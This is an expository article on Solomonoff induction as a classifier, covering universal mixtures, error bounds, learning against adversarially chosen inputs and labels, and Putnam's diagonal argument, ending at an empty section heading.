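# Solomonoff induction as a classifier: adversaries, uncomputability and cost

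## What is universal induction, and how can it classify?

Solomonoff induction, or universal induction, is a mathematical method for predicting the next item of a sequence from the items before it. Ray Solomonoff worked it out around 1960 and published it in 1964. The method considers every pattern that a computer program could produce, gives each pattern a starting weight that shrinks as the program gets longer, and lowers the weight of patterns that fit the data badly. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the method to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory consistent with the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest one.

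A classifier receives an input, such as an image of a handwritten character, and assigns a label to it. In online classification, the learner predicts each input's label and then finds out the true label before receiving the next input. A sequence predictor can be set up to do this in two ways, which use the same few definitions but have rather different guarantees.

### Programs, complexity and the universal mixture

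The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a chosen universal machine. A universal machine is an idealised computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a translator for that computer's language. The programs here are self-delimiting, meaning that each one marks its own end, so no program is the beginning of another. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million, because no program much shorter than the string will output it. The complexity of a function or probability distribution is likewise the length of the shortest program that computes it. No algorithm computes K(x) for every x, but a search for shorter programs can find increasingly better upper bounds.

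The self-delimiting condition limits the sum of the weights. Suppose each bit of a program is chosen by a coin flip. The flips begin with a particular program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Since no program is the beginning of another, these events exclude one another and their probabilities sum to at most one. Therefore 2^(−K) can serve as a starting weight, or prior, over all the objects that programs describe, with each extra bit of description halving the weight.

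The hypotheses that receive these weights are semimeasures, a generalization of probability measures. A probability measure μ gives every finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x, so μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x). A semimeasure only has to satisfy μ(x0) + μ(x1) ≤ μ(x), and its value on the empty string may be less than one. The missing probability belongs to programs that print x and then either halt or run forever without printing another bit.

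Solomonoff's universal mixture, M, averages over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. A function is lower semicomputable if some algorithm produces rising approximations that converge to its value, though the algorithm need not show how close they are. We can approximate M(x) this way by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a total once it prints a string that starts with x. The total never falls, but we can't tell whether a program that is still running will add to it later.

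Solomonoff himself considered a mixture over computable measures only. The trouble, as Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, explains, is that no algorithm can list exactly those. Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, enlarged the class around 1970 to the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which an algorithm can list. With ν standing for any member of that class, the mixture is

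M(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

and M is itself a member of the class over which it averages. There is a second description, equal to the first up to a constant factor. Feed the universal machine an endless stream of coin flips as its program. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x.

The property on which nearly everything else depends is dominance. M(x) is a sum of terms that are never negative, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

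M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x), for every string x and every ν in the class.

If a competitor ν has a 10-bit description, M gives every string, however long, at least 1/1,024 of the probability that ν gives it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, expresses this in terms of regret, the learner's total loss minus that of a chosen competitor on the same sequence. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor's loss is −log₂ p when it gave probability p to the symbol that came up, so M's total loss on x is −log₂ M(x). Dominance then limits M's regret against ν to K(ν) bits. This limit holds for each individual sequence, regardless of its source, including sequences chosen by an opponent.

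To turn M into predictions one has to decide what to do about the missing probability. The unnormalised prediction that bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). The normalised prediction rescales, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one:

M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

Suppose that M(x) = 0.10, M(x0) = 0.06 and M(x1) = 0.02. The unnormalised predictions are 0.6 for 0 and 0.2 for 1, and the remaining 0.2 is assigned to neither. Normalising them gives 0.75 and 0.25. Whether to normalise matters for classification but not for most of the theory, and researchers have mostly kept the unnormalised version for convenience.

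### How fast the predictions converge

The main justification for using M arrived late. According to *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Solomonoff gave the first error estimate 14 years after the theory itself. Suppose that a computable measure μ, with a self-delimiting program of k bits, generates the sequence. At every step, take the difference between the probability that μ gives to the next bit being 0 and the probability that M gives to it, and square it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the result in this form: the expected sum of these squares, over the whole infinite sequence, is at most

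k ln √2 + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that does not depend on μ. That is about 0.35 per bit of description. Other authors count the squared error on both symbols, which doubles the figure to k ln 2.

Because the sum is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors must tend towards zero, and there is a limit to how often they can be large. If μ has a 100-bit program, the sum is at most about 35, ignoring the constant. M's prediction then differs from the true probability by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average, however long the sequence runs.

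At each step, the squared difference between the predictions of M and μ is at most the relative entropy, which is the expected extra logarithmic loss from predicting with M when μ is the true distribution. The relative entropies along the sequence add up to the expected value of ln(μ(x)/M(x)). By dominance, the ratio μ(x)/M(x) is at most 2^k, apart from a constant factor, so the total is at most k ln 2 plus a constant.

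For a sequence with no randomness, such as the binary digits of π, the argument is simpler and the result is stronger, because it bounds the sum of the errors rather than the sum of their squares. Let p be the probability that M gives to the bit that actually comes next. The error at that step is 1 − p, which is at most ln(1/p). The one-step probabilities multiply to P, the probability M gives to the whole string so far, so the logarithms add up to ln(1/P). If a k-bit program computes the sequence, P is at least 2^(−k), up to a constant factor. The total error is therefore at most k ln 2 + O(1), or about 69 plus a constant for a 100-bit program. This total is the expected number of wrong guesses by a learner who guesses at random with M's probabilities.

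This bound is hard to improve by much. Hutter notes that a counting argument shows a number of errors proportional to K(μ) is unavoidable for most μ, and that no other prior with a short description improves the bound by more than a constant.

The bound limits the total error, but not when errors occur. Hutter gives the example of a sequence of only ones. After n ones, M assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the next symbol being 0. This probability is tiny for most large n, but it jumps whenever n has a short description, as 2^20 does. The jumps have a finite sum, so the bound still holds, but it offers little assurance that the very next prediction will be right.

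The bound for random data also requires a computable source. Hutter considers this a mild requirement, since a physical system that no program could model would overturn the widely held Church–Turing thesis. But Sterkenburg calls it an inductive assumption like any other, general but still restrictive, and hard to evaluate.

He also doubts that simplicity explains much of the method's success. The proof of convergence uses only dominance, and the same class of mixtures can be built from sources of random bits other than fair coin flips, in which case the weights no longer correspond to program lengths. He is right about convergence in the limit, which requires only that the true hypothesis have positive weight. But the error bound is generally ln(1/w), where w is that weight, so the preference for short programs determines how much error the bound allows in learning each truth.

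### What the choice of machine changes

All of these quantities depend on the choice of universal machine. By the invariance theorem, changing the machine alters K by at most an additive constant and M by at most a constant factor (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*). This is because each machine can run the other's programs with the help of a translator, and the length of the translator limits the difference.

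The constant can be large compared with the complexities of interest. Suppose a rule takes 20 bits on one machine, and a second machine needs a 300-bit translator to run the same program. The error bound is about 14 on the first machine and may be as high as 222 on the second. Both bounds are finite and ensure convergence, but a bound of 222 is of little use to a learner with fifty examples. Hutter expects the constant to be reasonable for natural machines. Sterkenburg points out that, for any given string, one can choose two machines that make the gap between its two complexities as large as one likes.

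Two versions of M may never agree, even in the limit. If a computable measure generates the data, both converge to its probabilities, and so to each other, with probability one. But according to Sterkenburg, for any two versions there are other sequences on which their predictions never converge. An opponent who chooses the sequence need not use a computable measure, so the convergence guarantee may not apply.

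### A small example

An example with three hypotheses can show how the learning works. The inputs are pairs of bits, and the learner's code gives three possible labelling rules lengths of 2, 3 and 5 bits, which are invented for the example. The first input is 00 and its true label is 0.

| Rule | Code length | Prior weight | Share before | Label for 00 | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 8/13 | 1 | 0 |
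| B: copy the first bit | 3 bits | 1/8 | 4/13 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C: 1 if the two bits differ | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/13 | 0 | 0.2 |

Before seeing the label, the learner gives probability 8/13, or about 0.62, to the label 1, because rule A, the shortest rule, outputs it. The true label refutes rule A. Rules B and C predicted it correctly, so their weights, 1/8 and 1/32, keep their four-to-one ratio, and their posterior probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The general update, given in Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, multiplies each hypothesis's share of the total weight by the probability it gave to the observed outcome, then divides by the probability the whole mixture gave to that outcome. For rule B, this is 4/13 times 1, divided by 5/13, which equals 0.8.

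Suppose the next input is 11. Rule B outputs 1 and rule C outputs 0, so the learner predicts 1 with probability 0.8. If the true label is 0, only rule C remains and the learner makes no further errors. Its total error is then 8/13 + 0.8, or about 1.4, which is well below the limit for a five-bit rule of 5 ln 2, or about 3.5. An input of 10 would have changed nothing, since all three rules label it 1. The learner can be wrong only on inputs where the remaining rules disagree, and it improves only after seeing the labels of such inputs.

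A single mismatched label need not eliminate a rule. If each rule allowed for one wrong label in ten, the first example would multiply A's weight by 0.1 and the weights of B and C by 0.9. Rule A would then have a posterior probability of about 0.15, compared with 0.68 for B and 0.17 for C.

### Two ways to classify

The obvious way to classify with M is to write inputs and labels into one long sequence, x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, where f is the true labelling rule. The inputs need a self-delimiting code, which marks where each one ends and its label begins. M then predicts the whole sequence bit by bit, but only its predictions for the labels are used. Rathmanner and Hutter phrase classification in this form as the question "what is the next number in the sequence".

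The convergence bound carries over, but it depends on the complexity of the whole sequence, inputs included, so it is small only when the combined complexity of the inputs and the rule is small. Bauwens and Kuznetsov give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films, given the video files. The rule is simple, but a realistic probability distribution over films would be enormously complex, if the idea even makes sense. Lattimore and colleagues make the same point about character recognition, where a fairly simple pattern probably links an image to its letter, but there is no reason to expect a simple process, or even a computable one, behind the choice of images.

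M also predicts the inputs, so a hypothesis can gain relative weight by predicting them well even if its labelling rule is wrong. One hypothesis might contain the correct rule but treat the input bits as coin flips, while another contains a wrong rule but happens to predict the inputs exactly. Each ten-bit input then multiplies the first hypothesis's weight by 1/1,024 and leaves the second's unchanged. The wrong hypothesis can keep the greater weight until a label refutes it, and there may then be another like it with a slightly longer program.

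Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalised prediction converges to the correct label whenever a computable rule fixes the labels, however irregular the inputs are. They also showed that this result requires normalisation. On some sequences in which every second bit repeats the one before it, the unnormalised prediction of the repeated bits does not converge to certainty, because the missing probability does not shrink to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov, who define M slightly differently, think that this failure occurs for some versions of M but not all.

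The other way is to put the prior directly on classifiers, without predicting the inputs. Each computable rule f receives the weight 2^(−K(f)). The learner keeps the rules that agree with all the labelled examples seen so far. For a new input x, the probability of the label 1 is the total weight of the surviving rules that output 1 on x, divided by the total weight of the surviving rules that output any label on x. The three-rule example worked this way. Some programs never produce an answer for some inputs, and nobody can identify them all in advance, so here too the totals are only lower semicomputable.

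Bauwens and Kuznetsov treat this construction in an appendix, using what they call online semimeasures. An online semimeasure is a function of a list of inputs and labels whose value stays the same when a new input is added and can fall only when a label is added. In the proof of the total error bound, the one-step probabilities are multiplied together, and each denominator cancels the numerator before it. With an online semimeasure, the inputs do not interrupt this cancellation, so only the weight of the labelling rule remains. The direct prior therefore has a total error of at most k ln 2 + O(1) for a rule of complexity k, whatever the inputs are. When M reads the joint sequence instead, the factors for the input bits stand between the labels and do not cancel.

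If the inputs have structure that hints at the labels, such as two well-separated clusters, a hypothesis about the joint sequence can exploit it before many labels have arrived. The direct prior loses this advantage because it is a prior over fixed rules, but it also gives an opponent who chooses the inputs much less to exploit.

### Kinds of adversary

Opponents differ in what they control. Some choose only the inputs, looking for examples that the learner still gets wrong under a fixed labelling rule. An opponent who also chooses the labels is far more dangerous. In the classic argument, due to the philosopher Hilary Putnam and summarised by Sterkenburg, the opponent computes the learner's prediction for the next bit, then supplies a bit to which the learner gave a probability of one half or less. Against any computable learner, this produces a computable sequence on which the predictions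 never converge. Other opponents may change an input slightly, so that the classifier mislabels it although its true label is the same (an adversarial example), or corrupt the training data so that the learner acquires a wrong rule (poisoning). The learner may also err without any outside opponent, because the mixture contains every program, including programs that predict correctly for a long time and then go wrong. By then, their correct predictions have given them a share of the weight.

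## Does it learn a fixed rule when an adversary picks the examples?

Suppose a fixed computable rule f determines every label and an adversary chooses the inputs. The adversary knows f and the learner's method and sees every prediction, but can't lie about a label or change the rule partway through. A learner that puts the prior directly on classifiers makes at most K(f) wrong predictions, where K(f) is the rule's complexity. The universal mixture M, applied to the inputs and labels as one long sequence, still learns the rule, but the known guarantees are weaker.

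### Counting mistakes by halving

The simplest learner goes through a list of candidate rules in order and always uses the first one that fits the labels so far. *Universal Learning Theory* (Hutter, 2011) calls this learning by enumeration. Each mistake eliminates at least the rule in use, so if the true rule is in place m, the learner makes at most m − 1 mistakes. There can be up to 2^20 self-delimiting programs of 20 bits or fewer, so in a list ordered by length, a 20-bit rule might be in place 2^20, and the limit would be about a million mistakes.

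Voting works far better. The learner uses the direct prior, which gives each rule g weight 2^(−K(g)), and predicts the label with the larger total weight among the surviving rules.

Let W be the total weight of the surviving rules. At the start W is at most 1, because the programs are self-delimiting. When the learner makes a mistake, the rules that voted for the wrong label had at least half of the votes by weight, and all of them go. Each mistake therefore cuts W to half of its previous value or less, and after m mistakes W is at most 2^(−m). The true rule f never disagrees with a label, so its weight always remains in W. Putting these together gives

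2^(−K(f)) ≤ W ≤ 2^(−m), and therefore m ≤ K(f).

If f is a 20-bit rule, it starts with a weight of 2^(−20), or about one millionth. After ten mistakes, the rules that still fit the examples have a total weight of at most 1/1,024. After twenty, the total is at most 2^(−20), which is f's own weight, so no other rule remains and a twenty-first mistake is impossible. Guessing at random in proportion to the weights would lower the limit to about 14, but that limit applies only to the average number of mistakes.

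The argument works for any inputs. An adversary can look for inputs on which f is in the minority, but each mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight. Repeating an old input can't cause a mistake, because every surviving rule already labels it correctly. Watching the learner's predictions doesn't help either. Lu (2023) points out in *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?* that an adversary who reacts to a deterministic learner is no stronger than one who fixes all the inputs in advance, since anyone who knows the method can work out the predictions beforehand.

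The adversary controls when the mistakes happen. They could present a billion inputs on which the heaviest rules all agree with f, and then one on which f differs from the rest. So a long run of correct predictions is no evidence that the mistakes are over.

No learner can make far fewer than K(f) mistakes for every rule f. Take k inputs and the 2^k rules that label them in all possible ways. Whatever a deterministic learner predicts, one of these rules gives the opposite label every time, so the learner makes k mistakes. Nick Littlestone turned this idea into a general measure in 1988. The Littlestone dimension of a class of rules is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every deterministic learner, even one built on the assumption that the true rule is in the class.

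Lu shows that a learner can guarantee a finite number of mistakes for each rule, with a limit that may differ from rule to rule, exactly when the class is a countable union of classes with finite Littlestone dimension. Computable rules meet this condition because there are only countably many programs, and a class that contains a single rule has dimension zero. Some uncountable classes also meet it, such as the rules that label one real number 1 and all the others 0. A learner who predicts 0 until the first 1 appears makes at most one mistake on any of them.

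Any ordering of the computable rules would keep the number of mistakes finite, so a preference for short programs isn't needed for that. Lu's general-purpose learner makes at most (d + n)² mistakes when the true rule is in the nth class and that class has dimension d. With one rule per class and the true rule in the millionth class, the limit is a trillion mistakes, compared with 20 for the weighted vote.

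The argument requires the rule to stay fixed. If the adversary could switch to any other rule that fits the old labels, the number of mistakes so far still could not exceed the complexity of the simplest rule that fits all the labels so far, but that complexity might keep rising. An adversary who chooses each label after seeing the prediction can exploit this. The bound also doesn't cover computing time, which can be prohibitive when cryptography hides the rule. No algorithm can carry out the full vote, because some programs never produce an output.

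### Reading inputs and labels as one sequence

When M predicts the joint sequence of inputs and labels, Solomonoff's bound grows with the complexity of the inputs as well as that of the labelling rule. In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's example of sorting black-and-white films from colour ones, suppose the labelling rule takes 1,000 bits to describe and a distribution over films takes a million. The bound on the sum of squared errors is then about 347,000, only 347 of which comes from the rule. If the adversary's inputs follow no computable distribution, the bound does not apply.

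Hutter described a very simple version of the problem in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009). Each even bit of a sequence repeats the odd bit before it, and the odd bits follow no computable pattern. The odd bits are the inputs and the even bits are their labels. A child would soon notice the repetition and predict the even bits perfectly, but nobody knew whether M would learn to do so.

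Lattimore and colleagues answered the question with their convergence theorem for normalised predictions. The proof compares programs that stop with programs that continue.

Take any program that outputs the correct history so far and then a wrong label. Because f is computable, another program can run it, check each label against f, and halt at the first wrong one. This converts every program that goes wrong at this point into one that outputs a finite string and stops. The halting programs for a string x have a total weight of about 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor, so M can't give the history with the wrong label much more weight than that. Changing the last bit of a string alters its complexity by at most a constant. The probability of the wrong label is therefore at most a constant times

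2^(−K(x)) / M(x),

where x is the history followed by the correct label.

The denominator counts every program whose output begins with x, and the numerator counts only those that stop exactly at the end of x. For a string of n ones, the denominator stays above a fixed constant because a short program prints ones forever. The numerator shrinks towards zero as n grows, because a program must contain a description of n to stop at the right place. The ratio therefore tends to zero for strings of ones, and Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky proved in 2010 that it does so along every infinite sequence.

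They did not publish the proof, however, and Lattimore and colleagues cite it as a private communication. Bauwens and Kuznetsov looked for a public version and found none. They say the lack of a public proof is also why nobody had worked out how fast the errors shrink. Andreev and Kumok (2014) provide some independent confirmation that the note exists, since they thank Miller for a copy and state the same result in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*. In a recent preprint, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the squared errors have a finite sum, which implies that the errors tend to zero. If the proof is correct, the convergence theorem no longer depends on the unpublished note.

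Without normalisation, the missing probability can spoil the prediction. Lattimore and colleagues show this with a procedure that, for any number n, builds a string z one bit at a time. Whenever the approximation to M gives one continuation of z more than 2^(−n), the procedure extends z with the other bit. Each extension excludes at least 2^(−n) of weight, so the procedure eventually stops extending z, and both continuations then have a weight of at most 2^(−n). The procedure needs only n as input, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)). When n is large, this is far larger than 2^(−n), so almost all of the weight at z belongs to programs that never print another bit.

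Joining such strings together and doubling every bit gives a sequence on which the unnormalised probability of the repeated bit falls short of 1 by a fixed amount infinitely often. But the probability of the correct bit always stays above some positive constant, while the probability of the wrong one still tends to zero, so a learner who picks the more probable label will eventually be right every time.

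The theorem also requires f to give an answer, or explicitly decline to predict, on every history that actually occurs. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that convergence fails for rules that may run forever instead of declining. An ordinary classifier that always returns a label meets this requirement.

### How fast M learns the labels

Lattimore and colleagues also asked whether the total error on the predictable bits might be at most proportional to K(f). Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that it is not. Their counterexample is the classifier that labels every input 0. For infinitely many values of N, there are N inputs on which the normalised prediction has a total error of at least a constant times

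log N / (log log N)².

The expression grows without limit, but extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, it is about 1.8 when N is 2^64 and reaches 10 only when N is about 2^1024, a number with more than 300 digits.

Larger errors are much rarer. Let e be the probability that the normalised prediction gives to the wrong label at a particular step, and let γ be any fixed number greater than 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that if a k-bit program computes the classifier within a fixed computable time limit, the sum of e^γ over all steps is at most

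O(k^(1+γ) · log^(2γ) k).

For squared errors, the bound is O(k³ log⁴ k). It doesn't depend on the inputs, so it holds even if an adversary chooses them.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov also consider general computable patterns, which may fix some bits of a sequence and leave others open in any computable arrangement. The bound for these patterns is O(k^(2γ) · 2^(γk)), which is exponential in the length of the program. The hidden constants make it pointless to calculate either bound for a particular rule, but we can compare how the bounds grow. When k increases from 20 to 40, the squared-error bound for classifiers becomes about 18 times larger, while the bound for general patterns becomes about 18 trillion times larger. They do not know whether a polynomial bound holds for general patterns.

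A sum of errors can diverge while the sum of their squares stays finite. If the errors were 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum would grow without limit, but the sum of their squares would never exceed 1.65. A finite sum of squares is still enough to bound a classifier's mistakes. A learner that always picks the more probable label makes a mistake only when e is at least 1/2, so each mistake adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squares, and the number of mistakes is at most four times that sum. An adversary who picks the inputs can therefore force only finitely many mistakes, and the bound is polynomial in k, again apart from logarithms.

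The divergence does affect a learner who guesses at random using M's probabilities. This learner's expected number of mistakes has no upper bound, even when every label is 0, though the mistakes would accumulate too slowly for anyone to notice.

The time limit is a mild restriction in practice. It can be as large as we like, provided some algorithm can compute it and we choose it before looking at the rules. Any classifier people run finishes within some such limit. But a larger limit makes the hidden constant larger, and for computable rules with no common time limit, the best bound Bauwens and Kuznetsov give is the exponential one.

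### The game behind the bounds

The proofs use a game that Andreev and Kumok designed for a related question. They proved that the ratio 2^(−K(x))/M(x), which tends to zero along every sequence, can still have an infinite sum along a sequence.

In Bauwens and Kuznetsov's version, Alice and Bob each spread at most one unit of probability over the binary strings, obeying the rule for semimeasures. They take turns, and can raise their values but never lower them. Both know the tree of all strings that agree with the pattern. Alice puts probability on continuations that break the pattern, and Bob tries to put enough probability nearby to make hers small by comparison. At each point where the pattern fixes the next bit, we divide Alice's probability for the wrong bit by Bob's total probability for the two possible bits, and raise the result to the power γ. Alice wins if these numbers add up to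 more than an agreed limit along some path through the tree.

A winning strategy for Bob gives an upper bound on M's errors. Suppose Alice ignores Bob and plays the rising approximations to M. Bob's replies then define a semimeasure B, which is lower semicomputable because his strategy is computable. By dominance, M is at least 2^(−K(B)) · B, up to a constant factor. M's error at each step is therefore at most about 2^(K(B)) times the ratio in the game, which Bob's strategy keeps small. For a general pattern Bob has to know the tree, so K(B) is about k, which makes the factor 2^(K(B)) exponential in k.

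Bob's strategy is easiest to follow for a fixed whole number C. We can treat the probability that Alice places on wrong bits as weights, totaling at most one, at the points where her strings leave the tree. Bob waits until some path has C points where Alice's weight is more than 1/C of his own probability. He then sends just enough extra probability along that path to bring one of those points back to the threshold. Sending δ offsets δ/C of Alice's weight at each of the C points, or δ in total. Alice has at most one unit of weight, so Bob never needs more than one unit of probability.

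Bob runs this strategy for many values of C at once, with a smaller share of his probability for each, so fewer than i(i + 1)2^i points on any path have a ratio above 2^(−i). Errors of about that size can then contribute roughly i² to the plain sum, which grows with i, but only about i²/2^i to the sum of squares, which adds up to a finite total over all i. In the game with squared ratios, Bob can keep the sum below 268.

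Alice can win the game with plain sums because she can place her weights gradually. She places a little weight, sees where Bob sends his probability, and then places more weight where he has little left. If she had to place all her weights first, Bob could divide his probability in proportion to them and hold the sum to at most one. Andreev and Kumok show that the obstacle is computational. Replacing M with a more powerful mixture that has access to the answers to the halting problem gives the sums in their question a fixed limit.

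For classifiers, Bauwens and Kuznetsov remove Bob's need to know the rule. He plays against all rules with programs of up to k bits at once, cutting off any program that exceeds the time limit. There may be about 2^k such rules, and if he divided his probability equally among them, the bound would again be exponential. A version of the halving argument reduces this number.

The construction starts with the most popular tree. At each bit of an input, this tree includes both branches, since the adversary could choose either. At each label, it follows the one that more rules output. The next step removes this tree and repeats the process on what remains, until nothing is left after k rounds. A rule leaves the popular tree only at a label where it is in the minority, so at most half of the rules at that point can leave with it. Bob has to play only k games and needs to know only the approximate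 size of k, so K(B) is tiny.

This grouping works because all classifiers predict at the same places, after each complete input. General patterns may predict at different places from one another, so they can't be grouped this way.

### Leaving the inputs without probabilities

M has these difficulties because it must assign probabilities to inputs that nobody has asked it to predict. *On-line probability, complexity and randomness* (Chernov, Shen and colleagues, 2008) had already developed a theory without this requirement. Its example is a referee who tosses a coin before each game in a tournament. We would suspect cheating if every toss could be computed by a simple rule from the newspaper printed before the game, but not if the rule used the next day's newspaper, which may report the toss. To express this we need probabilities for the coin, given everything known beforehand, but no probability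 distribution over newspapers.

Online semimeasures, introduced earlier with the direct prior on classifiers, describe interactive programs that use random bits. Such a program must label the first input before it receives the second. Chernov and colleagues prove that there is a largest lower semicomputable online semimeasure, up to a constant factor. One way to build it is to choose an interactive program at random, giving every program a nonzero chance, and run it. Bauwens and Kuznetsov call the result online algorithmic probability.

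Online algorithmic probability has the same error bound as the direct prior, k ln 2 + O(1), and needs neither normalisation nor a time limit. Its total error stays below a fixed constant on the inputs that make M's total error grow without limit for the constant-0 classifier. It can also learn more than fixed rules, because an interactive program can use earlier inputs and labels, such as by outputting 1 whenever an input is longer than the previous one. Online algorithmic probability is therefore a better basis for a classifier than M when an adversary picks the inputs.

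### Learning from a single batch

In practice, most classifiers learn from a batch of labelled examples and then label new inputs without being told whether they were right. A mistake bound is of little use here, since the mistakes could all come after training. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) therefore proposes a separate classifier for this setting.

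The no-free-lunch theorem is a well-known argument that no general-purpose method can succeed. If every possible labelling of a finite set of inputs is equally likely, all classification algorithms have the same expected error on the inputs outside the training set, which is one half when there are two labels. This is because the labels in the training set then give no information about the others, so an unseen label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. For example, if six of eight inputs have known labels, the other two can be labelled in four equally likely ways, and any pair of guesses gets one of the two wrong on average.

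Lattimore and Hutter accept the theorem but reject its assumption that all labellings are equally likely. If all colours of the sky were equally likely each day, a thousand years of blue skies would not help us predict tomorrow's colour. Almost all labellings in a uniform average are incompressible, so predicting them is like predicting coin flips. They propose using the normalised version of M as the prior over labellings instead. They first show that, under this prior, some algorithm has an expected error below one half when the inputs are all the strings of some large enough length and the training set contains all but a fixed number of them.

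The proof depends on one simple rule, which labels every input 1. This rule keeps at least a fixed share of the prior however many inputs there are, while the share of every rule that differs from it only on the few unseen inputs shrinks towards zero. An algorithm therefore gains by predicting 1 whenever all the training labels are 1. Lattimore and Hutter rightly call this result extremely weak, because the advantage could be tiny even though nearly all the labels are known. The result shows that the theorem's conclusion fails for a prior that favours simple rules, but not that real problems follow such a prior.

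The more useful result concerns a classifier that considers every way of labelling all the inputs, both training and test, and picks the simplest one that agrees with the training labels. The complexity of a labelling is −log₂ of the probability that M assigns to the list of labels when it is given the list of inputs. A labelling that follows a simple rule therefore counts as simple even if the inputs are complicated. The classifier is incomputable, like the others in this section.

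Whether Solomonoff induction learns the rule depends on who chooses the training examples. Lattimore and Hutter consider the sixteen four-bit strings, from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first bit. If the training set is the first eight strings, all the training labels are 0, and the simplest labelling that fits is probably 0 for everything. The classifier then gets the other eight strings wrong, because their labels are all 1. If the training strings are chosen by coin tosses instead, they very probably include some from both halves, and the classifier will probably find the right rule. With so few strings, the choice of universal machine can affect the outcome, but Lattimore and Hutter expect this effect to disappear with more than about a thousand inputs.

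An online learner would recover from the same trick. After eight strings labelled 0, it might predict 0 for the string 1000, but the true label would immediately refute the constant rule. The batch learner never sees that label, so an adversary who chooses the training set can make it misclassify every test input, even when the true rule is only a few bits long.

Random selection prevents this, for a reason based on Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose there are 100,000 inputs, a biased coin puts each one in the training set with probability 0.1, and the true rule takes 20 bits. The classifier picks a labelling at least as simple as the true one, so both together take at most 40 bits to describe. Each input where they differ is an error, and it must be outside the training set because the chosen labelling fits all the training labels. Knowing both labellings therefore reveals the coin toss for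 each of these inputs. Since an input had a 0.9 probability of being left out, each error gives log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, of information about the tosses.

But a list of random coin tosses can't be compressed by more than a constant, so the errors can't provide more information than it takes to describe the two labellings, plus some overhead. In Lattimore and Hutter's bound, this overhead is about 41 bits for 100,000 inputs, plus a constant. Without the constant, the limit is 81 bits, which allows at most about 535 errors among the 90,000 test inputs, or 0.6%. Lattimore and Hutter expect the constants in such bounds to be around 100 to 500 for a natural universal machine. A constant of 500 bits would raise the limit to about 3,800 errors, or 4%.

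The bound limits the proportion of errors over the whole test set, but does not identify which inputs the classifier gets wrong. An adversary who chooses the test inputs after training can present only the inputs it gets wrong. The learner receives no further labels, so it could be wrong every time.

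## What if the adversary picks the labels after studying the learner?

An adversary who can run the learner's program and choose both the inputs and the labels can make any computable learner wrong on every example. Before giving each label, the adversary computes what the learner will predict and then gives the opposite one.

Suppose a learner predicts whichever label has been more common so far, and 0 in a tie. The first round is a tie, so the learner predicts 0 and the adversary answers 1. The learner then predicts 1 and the adversary answers 0, which restores the tie. The labels keep alternating, and the learner gets every one wrong even though the pattern is simple. A better learner might check for alternation, but then the adversary would run that learner instead and produce a different sequence.

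### Putnam's diagonal argument

Putnam published this argument in 1963 against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to define how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. According to *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018), Putnam took Carnap's programme to be the design of a universal learning machine and set two conditions for the machine. If the observations follow a computable pattern, the probability that the machine gives to the next observation in the pattern must eventually rise above one half and stay there. The machine must also be computable.

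No computable predictor learns every computable sequence of labels. Let p be any computable predictor. Starting from the empty history, the adversary computes the probability that p gives to the next label being 1. If that probability is above one half, the adversary makes the label 0, and otherwise makes it 1. It then adds the label to the history and repeats. Since p is an algorithm, so is this procedure, and the labels form a computable sequence. But p never gives the correct label a probability above one half, so it never learns the sequence.

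Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains every infinite sequence of digits. Given any list, Cantor built a missing sequence that differs from the first sequence in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on.

Putnam's own version assumed less about the machine. He required only that, for any computable pattern, we can calculate how many more confirming observations would push the machine's probability for the next one above one half. The adversary can therefore supply that many 1s, so that the machine predicts another 1, and then supply a 0. Repeating this forever gives a computable sequence on which the machine is wrong infinitely often.

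The adversary's labels can even follow a fixed rule. If the inputs are all different and arrive in a computable order, each input gets one label that an algorithm can compute, so the labels define a computable classifier f. The weighted vote over all computable rules would make at most K(f) mistakes on f, while the computable learner is wrong every time. This is another way to see that no algorithm can carry out the weighted vote.

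Putnam thought scientists escape the problem by proposing theories. In his hypothetico-deductive method, people propose hypotheses over time, and the learner always uses the earliest one that fits the data. If anyone proposes the true hypothesis, the learner eventually adopts it and keeps it. Sterkenburg objects that Putnam is comparing a general framework with a specific method. If an algorithm supplies the proposals, the whole procedure is computable and the adversary can label against it too. If the proposals come from outside, the guarantee depends on someone proposing the true hypothesis.

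Solomonoff also saw that "any computable prediction method can not be complete" (quoted in Brand and Dowe, 2016, *The IMP game*), where a complete method is one that learns every computable regularity. He added that every computable method makes catastrophically poor predictions for a large space of regularities.

### How complex a strong predictor must be

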